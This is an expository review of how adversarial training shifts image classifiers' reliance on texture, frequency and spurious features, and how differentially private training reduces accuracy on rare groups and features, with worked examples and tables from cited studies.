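Earlier work mostly treated adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that fool a model, as aberrations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they exploit patterns that really do predict the label. In their framework, a feature is a function $f$ that computes a number from the input, and the label $y$ is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

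$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in S} y\,f(x+\delta)\right] > 0.$$

A feature can be useful but non-robust. Suppose a feature averages 0.1 in favour of the correct label, and an attacker can shift it by 0.3. The attack lowers its average to −0.2, so it favours the wrong label. A robust feature can still be spurious, like the colour tint that Moayeri and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 images.

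To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that contained mainly robust features. For each CIFAR-10 image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the result the original image's label. Because they chose the unrelated image without regard to the label, features that the adversarially trained network ignored should no longer have predicted the label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate on the normal test set and fairly resistant to attack. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance.

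They then built the opposite kind of training set, in which only non-robust features predicted the label. They perturbed each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, and relabelled it as that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". The table shows how well networks trained on these sets classified normal, correctly labelled test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

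| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing evidence, although its figures are the lowest. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that relies on visible features will classify the dogs in the test set as cats. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the tiny perturbations, since guessing would give 10%.

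*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights and do not use predictive features of the data. Adversarial training may remove some of these bugs without changing which features a network relies on, but it should still reduce reliance on non-robust features. Because non-robust features help predict the label, relying on them less helps explain why adversarially trained networks are less accurate on normal images.

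### Shape and texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced a way to test what replaces fragile patterns. It used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. It concluded that standard convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply small filters across the whole image, mostly classify these images by texture.

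Zhang and Zhu (2019) found in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* that adversarial training makes networks rely less on texture. They repainted test photographs in the style of random paintings, which destroys most texture but keeps the overall shape. For each network, they counted only images that it had classified correctly before repainting. They also trained an ordinary network to low accuracy to check whether lower accuracy alone could produce the same result.

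On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, the ordinary network classified 16.8% of the repainted images correctly, the weakened one 9.8%, and the nine adversarially trained networks between 19.8% and 22.5%. The difference was larger on Tiny ImageNet, where the two networks without adversarial training scored about 7% and the adversarially trained ones between 15.1% and 21.1%. Zhang and Zhu also cut photographs into squares and shuffled them, which preserves texture but breaks up shapes. The adversarially trained networks usually lost more accuracy on these images than the other two.

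These results are good evidence of less reliance on texture, but not necessarily of greater skill with shape. The usual "shape bias" score doesn't distinguish the two either, because it is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. If a network follows the shape in 20 out of 100 images and the texture in 60, its shape bias is 25%. If training then cuts the texture answers to 20 and leaves the shape answers at 20, the score doubles to 50%.

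In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on both the usual images and a new set. Each new image shows only a shape or only a texture, and the score depends on how highly the network ranks the correct class among all its classes. Adversarial training appeared to increase the preference for shape substantially on the usual images (p = 0.00005), but the preference did not change significantly on the new ones (p = 0.49), and the networks did not get better at using either cue.

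This weakens the claim about shape but doesn't refute it. Kim and colleagues had expected adversarial training not to affect the preference, and took the lack of an effect as a sign that their test worked. Also, showing cues separately measures what a network can recognise, but doesn't show which cue it follows when the two conflict.

Researchers disagree about whether standard CNNs are biased towards texture in the first place. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time and found that standard CNNs rely mainly on local shapes. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that most units in adversarially trained networks detect low-level features and favour neither shape nor texture strongly. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields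 robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that one adversarially trained network had a shape bias well below the human range and, like its baseline, grouped images mainly by scene.

### Splitting an image into frequencies

Texture and shape are hard to separate cleanly, whereas frequency has an exact definition. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as a sky that gets paler towards the horizon, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next, such as grain or fine fur. The Fourier transform computes how much of each pattern an $M \times N$ image contains:

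$$\mathcal{F}(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i\left(um/M \,+\, vn/N\right)}.$$

Here $x(m,n)$ is the brightness of one pixel, and $u$ and $v$ set how many times the wave repeats down and across the image. The inverse transform adds the patterns back together to recover the image.

For example, a row of four pixels with brightness 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 is the sum of three patterns:

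| Pattern | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow wave | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Fast wave | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

A low-pass filter removes the fast wave and leaves 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. A high-pass filter keeps only the fast wave.

Zhang and Zhu applied both kinds of filter to Caltech-256. After low-pass filtering, an adversarially trained network still correctly classified 71.1% of the images it had got right before filtering, compared with 15.8% for the ordinary network. After high-pass filtering, the adversarially trained network scored 3.6% and the ordinary network 16.5%. The weakened ordinary network scored much like the normal one on both tests, so low accuracy does not explain the difference.

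Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, made a more detailed map of sensitivity. They built an image $U_{i,j}$ that contains a single wave pattern, scaled to length 1, and added it to each test image $X$:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

The sign $r$ is +1 or −1 at random, and $v$ sets the strength, which was 4 for CIFAR-10. They measured the network's error rate on the altered images at each frequency and plotted the results on a grid with the lowest frequencies in the centre. This comes close to measuring feature reliance directly, because it alters one frequency and holds the others fixed. However, every added wave has the same strength, while natural images contain much more low-frequency than high-frequency content, so the grid doesn't show how much a network uses each frequency in ordinary photographs.

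The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest. When Yin and colleagues added noise that contained only the lowest frequencies, the adversarially trained network made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one.

### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

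This pattern suggests that adversarial training should improve accuracy on images with corruptions that mainly affect fine detail, such as noise and blur, and reduce it for corruptions that vary gradually across the image, such as fog and lower contrast. The table gives Yin and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10, averaged over five severity levels. The last column shows each network's accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on unaltered images.

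| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 70% → 95% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% | 56% → 79% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 76% → 94% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 59% → 92% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.6% | 88% → 96% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 85% → 88% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 93% → 83% |

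Fog is the only one of the 15 corruptions tested for which the share fell. Accuracy dropped less on low-contrast images than on unaltered ones, so this comparison doesn't show a specific weakness to contrast. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) provides stronger evidence. In its networks, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% at the most severe contrast level. The damage from fog also grew with severity. Adversarial training reduced accuracy from 94.9% to 86.8% in the lightest fog and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the heaviest.

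An average over corruptions can hide such losses. In Yin and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 77% to 81%. But errors in fog nearly tripled, and the model did 8% worse on another standard measure, which divides the errors on each corruption by the baseline's errors. Averages also depend on which corruptions a benchmark includes, and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) notes that most of the common ones mainly affect high frequencies. Moayeri and colleagues used similar overall ImageNet-C results as a control, but those results could therefore hide opposite changes on different corruptions.

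Frequency doesn't fully explain the results on fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, which carry much of the content of a photograph. The weakness on fog also appeared in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), where $\ell_2$ adversarial training improved results for every broad category of corruption but worsened them for the individual corruptions fog and contrast.

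### Ignoring changes that matter

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when an image changes slightly, but some slight changes alter the correct answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls a model excessively invariant if its answer stays the same when the true label changes. The paper studies MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on which networks can withstand quite large perturbations.

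For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

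When the program could change only a few pixels (25 in the median successful case), it succeeded for 55 of the 100 digits. When it could change every pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, it succeeded for 37. The researcher working by hand under the same limit succeeded for 88%.

Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often networks gave the new label that people had chosen. On the images with few changed pixels, an ordinary network did so 80% of the time, compared with 56% for a network adversarially trained under $\ell_\infty$ and 27% for one trained under $\ell_2$. On images with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the ordinary network matched people's label 33% of the time, and the network trained to withstand such changes 0% of the time. The sets of images were small, but a further test with networks trained to withstand changes of various sizes also found that the larger the changes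 a network was trained to withstand, the less often it agreed with people.

Mathematical guarantees of robustness do not prevent this failure. One network came with a proof that at least 87% of its answers on the MNIST test set would be correct after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits, but its answers matched people's labels on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the changes never altered the correct label.

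Such a network can still do well on the ordinary test set if the data contain what Tramèr and colleagues call overly robust features. In a simplified version of their example, a core feature is +1/2 or −1/2 and always determines the label. A spurious feature is +1 or −1 and nearly always agrees with the label in the training data, but hardly predicts it elsewhere. A perturbation of 0.6 can reverse the core feature but not the spurious one, so a network trained to withstand such perturbations does best by relying on the spurious feature. Moayeri and colleagues found the same effect of scale in their linear model. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be an overly robust feature, because it predicts the digit 8 and withstands changes of 0.4.

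It is less clear how often this happens with photographs, where researchers train with much smaller perturbations. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes perturbations within a standard limit of 8/255 per pixel that made people see a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea. A network that kept its original answer on these images would count as robust on a benchmark but disagree with people. The examples came from attacks on one particular system, so they don't show how common such images are.

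### Readable gradients and better transfer

Besides helping a network resist attacks, adversarial training can make its gradients easier for people to interpret. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows which small changes to an image would most affect the network's answer. In ordinary networks this gradient tends to look like noise, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that in adversarially trained networks it follows edges and other features that people recognise. Yin and colleagues suggest that the shift towards low frequencies may explain this difference.

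Making a model more robust doesn't always make its gradients more meaningful. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared models' gradients with independent estimates of the changes that would make an image more typical of the data. The similarity rose with robustness at first, then fell for excessively robust networks.

Adversarially trained networks can also be better starting points for new tasks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared them with ordinary networks on 12 classification tasks and on locating and outlining objects. The adversarially trained networks consistently matched or beat the ordinary ones, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. This is compatible with the wider background gaps on Waterbirds, because average accuracy on a new task can rise while accuracy on an unusual subgroup falls.

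Robustness may also carry over to new tasks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that certain simplified transformers, once adversarially pretrained, stay robust on synthetic tasks they have never seen. Ordinary pretraining does not achieve the same robustness, even with unlimited data.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

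Most of the early experiments used CNNs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested newer networks, including vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that two adversarially trained networks classified differently, each with high confidence. For example, one network classified a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels.

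The four networks used to create the pictures agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be 50%, because each person's choice matched exactly one of two networks, so these results show only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. Another 17 adversarially trained networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Agreement with people did not increase significantly with robustness.

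Reznik and colleagues did not include ordinary networks in their experiment, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought the classifiers closer to human judgement. They cite earlier work with simpler images, where people usually agreed with adversarially trained networks rather than ordinary ones. Adversarial training may therefore reduce the difference between networks and human vision but still leave a large one.

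Developers now also apply adversarial training to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, whose image encoder is part of many systems that describe pictures. Some of the older findings hold for CLIP too, including the gain in interpretability. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning made the image encoder much less sensitive to small random changes in pixels. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), adversarially tuned encoders gave better measures of how similar two images look, and the researchers could more easily reconstruct what the encoders treated as similar. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports a similar gain in interpretability for CLIP's text encoder.

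Adversarially trained encoders are also weak against fog when used in models that answer questions about images, but they lose their advantage on noise and blur. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) tested one such model, LLaVA, with several encoders. Between the lightest and the heaviest fog, its score fell by 14% with the original CLIP encoder, and by 84% and 82% with two adversarially fine-tuned versions, FARE and Sim-CLIP. Those versions also lost more than half their score on some noise and blur corruptions, where the original CLIP did better. In one example from *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), LLaVA with the FARE encoder described a lightly blurred photograph as a table with a vase of flowers, but at a medium level of blur it described a room with a window.

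A shift from high to low frequencies can't by itself explain losses on both fog and noise. *Robust-LLaVA* attributes them to fine-tuning, which probably damaged abilities that CLIP had gained from its much larger original training set. An encoder with large-scale adversarial training lost less in fog (57%), but still far more than ordinary CLIP. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training from the start, on web-scale data, instead of fine-tuning a finished encoder. Their models recognised new kinds of images better and described fewer non-existent objects than the comparison models, so at least part of the damage seems to depend on when and how developers apply adversarial training.

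## Differentially private training and rare features

Differentially private training discourages models from learning features that appear in only a few training examples, because a model that learned them could reveal something about those examples. Several studies have found that DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise, lowers accuracy most for small or difficult groups. It is less clear whether DP-SGD also makes models rely more on spurious features, because most of the evidence is either theoretical or limited to accuracy figures for groups.

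A training algorithm $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

If $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ is close to zero, adding one person's record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy and requires more noise.

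### One step of DP-SGD

Suppose that in a batch of 100 examples, 95 each have a gradient of 1 on the weight for a common feature. The other five each have a gradient of 4 on the weight for a rare feature, which is larger because the model still gets these examples wrong. The clipping limit is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5.

| | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 95 | 5 |
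| Gradient per example | 1 | 4 |
| Total before clipping | 95 | 20 |
| Total after clipping | 95 | 5 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 19 | 1 |

Clipping cuts the rare feature's total from 20 to 5 and leaves the common feature's at 95. Both weights get the same amount of noise, which barely affects the common feature but is as large as the rare feature's total. In about 16% of such steps, the noise would make the rare feature's weight move in the wrong direction.

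A higher clipping limit would not help, because the noise must grow in proportion to the limit to give the same privacy. With a limit of 4, the rare total is 20 again, but the noise is also 20, so the rare feature's ratio is still 1. The common feature's ratio falls to 4.75. More generally, if $k$ examples share a feature and the noise is $\sigma$ times the clipping limit, the feature's signal-to-noise ratio in one step cannot exceed $k/\sigma$, however large the gradients are.

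Longer training does not overcome this limit either. If the noise per step stayed the same, 100 steps with unchanged gradients would increase the signal a hundredfold and the accumulated noise only tenfold. But the privacy budget has to cover every step. As Xu and Chen (2026) explain in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, the noise variance in each step must therefore grow in proportion to the number of steps, which cancels the gain.

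### Unequal losses of accuracy

The finding that differentially private training reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others goes back to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). In their most detailed experiment, they cut the number of training images of the digit 8 in MNIST from 5,851 to 500, so that a batch of 256 contained only two or three. An ordinary network still classified 97% of the 8s in the test set correctly. With either clipping or noise alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93%. With both, it fell to 77%, while accuracy on the digit 2, which was not rare, fell only from 99% to 98%.

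The gradients help explain the difference. After 60 epochs of private training, the average gradient for the 8s still had a length of 110, compared with 11 for the common digits. The network had much left to learn about the 8s, but clipping reduced each of their gradients to a length of 1, and the noise was nearly as large.

The same pattern appeared in other tasks. A gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned ones. A tweet sentiment classifier lost more accuracy on African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 training examples. Rarity was not the only factor. In a dataset of plants and animals, reptiles were relatively rare, but the private model did well on them. In age classification, the groups on which the ordinary model was already less accurate tended to lose the most accuracy.

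Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained models to predict the next word in Reddit posts, using a version of the algorithm that clips each user's contribution. The private and ordinary models were both about 18% accurate, but the private ones predicted fewer different words. They did worse than the ordinary models for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and much better for users with very small vocabularies. The private models therefore favoured the most popular words more, which average accuracy did not show. The experiment did not test which parts of the preceding text the models used.

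Clipping changes the direction of a training step as well as its length. In the worked example, the ratio of the common feature's total to the rare feature's is 4.75 to 1 before clipping and 19 to 1 after. A higher learning rate can make up for a shorter step, but it cannot restore the original ratio.

Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, separated clipping's effects on the length and direction of training steps by training networks without noise on a version of MNIST with few 8s. A network that took steps in the original direction but with the clipped length reached 93.5% accuracy on the 8s, while one that took steps in the clipped direction but with the original length reached 84.1%. On the digit 2, the figures were 99.0% and 96.8%. Changing the direction therefore did more harm, especially to the rare class.

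### The feature-to-noise ratio

Xu and Chen derived how these effects depend on the strength and frequency of a feature. They studied a small convolutional network with two layers, whose inputs consist of one patch with a feature and one patch of random noise. Each class $i$ has a majority feature and a minority feature, both of which always indicate the correct class. The feature-to-noise ratio for group $j$ (majority or minority) of class $i$ is

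$$\mathcal{F}_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert u_{i,j}\rVert_2}{\sigma_n},$$

where $\lVert u_{i,j}\rVert_2$ is the strength of the feature and $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the privacy noise. After $T$ steps, with high probability, the group's test loss is at most

$$e^{-\Omega\left(\Lambda_{i,j}\gamma_{i,j}\lVert u_{i,j}\rVert_2^2\, T/m\right)} L^{(0)}_{i,j} + O\left(\frac{1}{\Lambda_{i,j}\,\gamma_{i,j}\sqrt{n}}\right) + O\left(\frac{m}{\mathcal{F}_{i,j}\,\gamma_{i,j}\,\Lambda_{i,j}}\right).$$

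Here $L^{(0)}_{i,j}$ is the loss before training, $n$ the number of training examples, $m$ the number of filters per class and $\gamma_{i,j}$ the group's share of the data. The symbols $\Omega$ and $O$ leave out constant factors. The clipping factor is $\Lambda_{i,j} = C/(\lVert u_{i,j}\rVert_2 + \sigma_p\sqrt{d})$, where $C$ is the clipping limit, $\sigma_p$ the spread of the random patch and $d$ its dimension.

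The first term shrinks as training continues, and the second shrinks with more data. The third comes from the privacy noise and remains. Xu and Chen identify three sources of unequal harm in this bound: some groups have weaker features, some have larger gradients, which clipping reduces more, and some have fewer examples.

The first two partly offset each other, because a stronger feature also produces larger gradients. Substituting the definitions into the third term gives

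$$\frac{m}{\mathcal{F}_{i,j}\,\gamma_{i,j}\,\Lambda_{i,j}} = \frac{m\,\sigma_n}{C\,\gamma_{i,j}}\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_p\sqrt{d}}{\lVert u_{i,j}\rVert_2}\right).$$

Since the noise grows in proportion to the clipping limit, $\sigma_n/C$ is fixed for a given privacy level. A feature's strength therefore matters mainly when the feature is weak compared with the random patch. For a very strong feature, only its share of the data matters, as in the worked example.

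In Xu and Chen's synthetic data, the strongest feature had a strength of 4 and a 44% share, and the weakest a strength of 0.5 and an 11% share. With $\sigma_p = 0.2$ and $d = 100$, the third term is about 13 times as large for the weakest feature as for the strongest. When they trained networks on these data, more noise generally raised the loss and widened the gaps between groups. These results matter because comparing upper bounds cannot by itself prove that one group does worse than another. Xu and Chen also proved a lower bound on the expected loss, and it too rises as the feature-to-noise ratio falls.

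Accuracy can change more abruptly than loss. In simulations with two equally common classes, Xu and Chen found a sharp boundary between harmless and harmful noise levels. A model's answer changes only when the wrong class gets the higher score, so the same amount of noise could leave accuracy intact on a strong feature but ruin it on a weak one.

### Does the noise weaken robustness?

Xu and Chen also argue that private training makes networks easier to attack. Each step adds noise to the weights in random directions that have nothing to do with the classes. The noise accumulates and makes the weights larger, and an attacker can exploit large weights, as in the linear model of adversarial training. For an attacker with budget $\bar\zeta$ under the $\ell_p$ norm, their bound on the loss gains the term

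$$O\left(\bar\zeta\, d^{\,1-1/p}\left[\frac{CT}{m} + \frac{\sigma_n\sqrt{Td}}{m} + \sigma_0\sqrt{d}\right]\right).$$

The three parts in brackets limit how much the clipped gradients, the privacy noise and the random starting weights (with spread $\sigma_0$) can contribute to the size of the weights.

This shows how noise could reduce robustness, but not that private networks are less robust than ordinary ones. An ordinary network's weights can also grow, with no clipping to limit them. In the synthetic experiment, private training reduced robustness only for certain groups. Xu and Chen cite earlier work on both sides, including a finding that privately fine-tuned models may be robust in some settings.

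### Padded and rotated images

To test the theory on real images, Xu and Chen added a border in the background colour to each image and shrank the result to the original size. They treated the object as the feature and the background as noise, so a wider border should lower the feature-to-noise ratio. They trained the networks with $\epsilon = 3$, and the attacks changed each pixel by at most 4/255.

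| Padding | 0% | 26% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 97% | 95% | 86% |
| MNIST under attack | 95% | 89% | 50% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58% | 54% | 51% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

All the networks in the table are private, so these figures don't show how much of the fall in MNIST accuracy under attack, from 95% to 1%, is due to privacy. The fall is striking because the perturbations are so small, but an ordinary network would probably also lose accuracy, since a smaller digit has fewer pixels and less detail. In a similar test, accuracy on the digit 5 fell from 97% to 71% when the number of training images of that digit was reduced from 3,000 to 100, but this test also lacked an ordinary network for comparison. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment with the digit 8 includes one, so it is better evidence on rare classes.

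The other test concerned a common way of making private models more accurate. Developers first train a model on public data without privacy, then fine-tune it privately on the sensitive data. It starts with useful features and needs fewer noisy steps. Xu and Chen argue that this works less well when the two datasets have different features. In their model, a rotation by an angle $\theta$ turns the first class's feature $u_1$ into

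$$u_1' = \cos\theta\, u_1 + \sin\theta\, u_2,$$

where $u_2$ is the other class's feature. Beyond 45°, the new feature resembles the wrong class more than the right one. Their bound on the loss therefore rises with the angle, and pretraining can even leave a model worse off than training from scratch.

They pretrained networks on upright images, rotated the test-set images, and used some of these for private fine-tuning and the rest for testing.

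| Rotation | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 70% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

The ResNet did much better than the other CIFAR-10 network on upright images but worse at 45° and beyond, so a high score on familiar data did not predict how well private fine-tuning would adapt the network. These results agree with the theory, but they don't establish that privacy caused the losses. There are again no results for ordinary fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning sets contained only part of the test images; a small dataset could limit any method. Rotating a photograph by 45° also differs from rotating a feature by 45° in the mathematical model.

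### Rare patterns and signal strength

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, give stronger evidence that private training changes what a network learns. They studied atypical examples, such as badly written digits, which lack the usual features of their class. A network trained without differential privacy can classify many of these by memorising unusual patterns from similar training examples.

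In their synthetic data, each input contains a signal shared by the whole class and a random part whose structure also depends on the class. They measured how closely the network's weights aligned with each. In an ordinary network, the two alignments were similar in size. In a private network, alignment with the random patterns was much lower than with the shared signal, and even became negative. This comparison comes close to directly measuring a shift between two features.

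The shift reduced accuracy when the shared signal was very weak. Ordinary networks could still do well in that case if the random patterns differed enough between classes, but private networks did much worse. When the signal was strong, private networks were almost perfectly accurate.

A theory by Zhang, Xie and colleagues helps explain why. In their bound for atypical examples, the privacy noise enters through a term that grows with $\sqrt{d}$, because a memorised pattern is spread over many dimensions and picks up noise in all of them. The corresponding term for the shared signal does not. However, the theory defines atypical examples by how well they match the weights of an ordinary network. This definition selects examples that suit ordinary training, so we should expect some drop under any other kind of training.

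Their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 avoid this problem. They ranked test images by how much each one added to the variation within its class, and this ranking does not depend on a trained network. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on typical and atypical images, but private networks with $\epsilon = 8$ were clearly less accurate on the atypical ones.

Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, studied how strong a signal must be for a private network to learn it. They left out clipping, so their results cover only the effect of the privacy noise. Their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the useful signal in the input with the random part of the input, not with the privacy noise. An ordinary network learns the signal if $\text{SNR}^q \cdot n$ is large enough, where $q > 2$ is a property of the network. A private network also needs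 $\text{SNR} \cdot n\epsilon$ to be large enough.

The second condition does not show much on its own. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it is stricter than the first only if $\epsilon$ is below $n^{1/q-1}$, but the theorem assumes $\epsilon$ is above $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is larger. For example, with $n = 1{,}000$ and $q = 3$, the first condition requires an SNR of about 0.1, while the second, at $\epsilon = 0.2$, requires only 0.005.

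Ding and colleagues' experiments support the claim better. At an SNR of 0.6, private training with $\epsilon = 5$ and $\epsilon = 1$ learned the signal much as ordinary training did. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, signal learning no longer stayed above noise memorisation, but it did when they raised the SNR to 3.

Ding and colleagues also found that private training can make a network memorise more noise, whereas Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that it suppresses this memorisation. The two results apply to different settings. In Ding and colleagues' data, the random part of the input is unrelated to the label, so memorising it never helps. In Zhang, Xie and colleagues' study, the random part carries information about the class, and clipping also limits how much the network can learn from each example.

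Zhang, Xie and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Shi and colleagues, who showed that gradient descent with privacy noise can generalise better than ordinary gradient descent if the signal is not too weak. Xu and Chen describe this result as applying to data with very many dimensions, and their own as applying to data with a moderate number. All these theories concern two-layer networks, so we can't tell from them which case applies to a large modern model.

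### Ways to reduce the gap

Larger batches help because more examples of a rare feature contribute to each training step. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, larger batches narrowed the accuracy gap between the digits 8 and 2, but they also weakened privacy, and overall accuracy was still lower than without differential privacy.

Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, used batches of 1,024 on two datasets with spurious correlations. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, they fine-tuned a pretrained network. Accuracy was lowest at $\epsilon = 1$ and improved with looser privacy, both on average and for the worst group. They concluded that large batches can help reduce the disparity between groups. They found no such benefit on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. The usual pretraining data include some of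 the same bird photographs, which would have invalidated the privacy guarantee, so they trained this network from scratch.

They attribute the difference to pretraining, which is plausible, but the two tests also used different images and tasks. The main experiments did not include small batches, so they don't isolate the effect of batch size. The rotation tests also suggest that pretraining may help less when the public and private data differ.

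Other remedies change how clipping works. Esipova and colleagues divided nearly all gradients in a batch by the same number, which preserves the direction of the step. They clipped only the gradients above a high limit that adapts during training. The table compares their results with those of ordinary training and standard DP-SGD. The task on CelebA was to classify gender.

| Test images | Ordinary | DP-SGD | Shared scaling |
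|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 2 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| MNIST, digit 8 (rare) | 84.3% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
| CelebA, without glasses | 95.8% | 86.5% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, with glasses | 89.7% | 74.0% | 84.5% |

The method recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy for the rare groups. The worked example suggests why. Dividing every gradient by 4 would restore the original balance between the common and rare features, but with noise of 5 the rare feature's signal-to-noise ratio would still be 1.

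*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) reports a weakness in such adaptive methods. As a model learns the majority of examples, their gradients shrink, and the clipping limit shrinks with them. The limit may become so low that the examples the model still gets wrong have almost no influence on training.

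They illustrated this with a model that estimates the average of a set of numbers, of which 60% are near 0 and 40% near 1. The correct answer is 0.4. For a fixed clipping limit $C$ below 0.6, the estimate settles where the two groups' pushes balance:

$$0.6\,\hat\mu = 0.4\,C, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat\mu = \tfrac{2}{3}C.$$

As the limit shrinks towards zero, so does the estimate, and the minority no longer counts.

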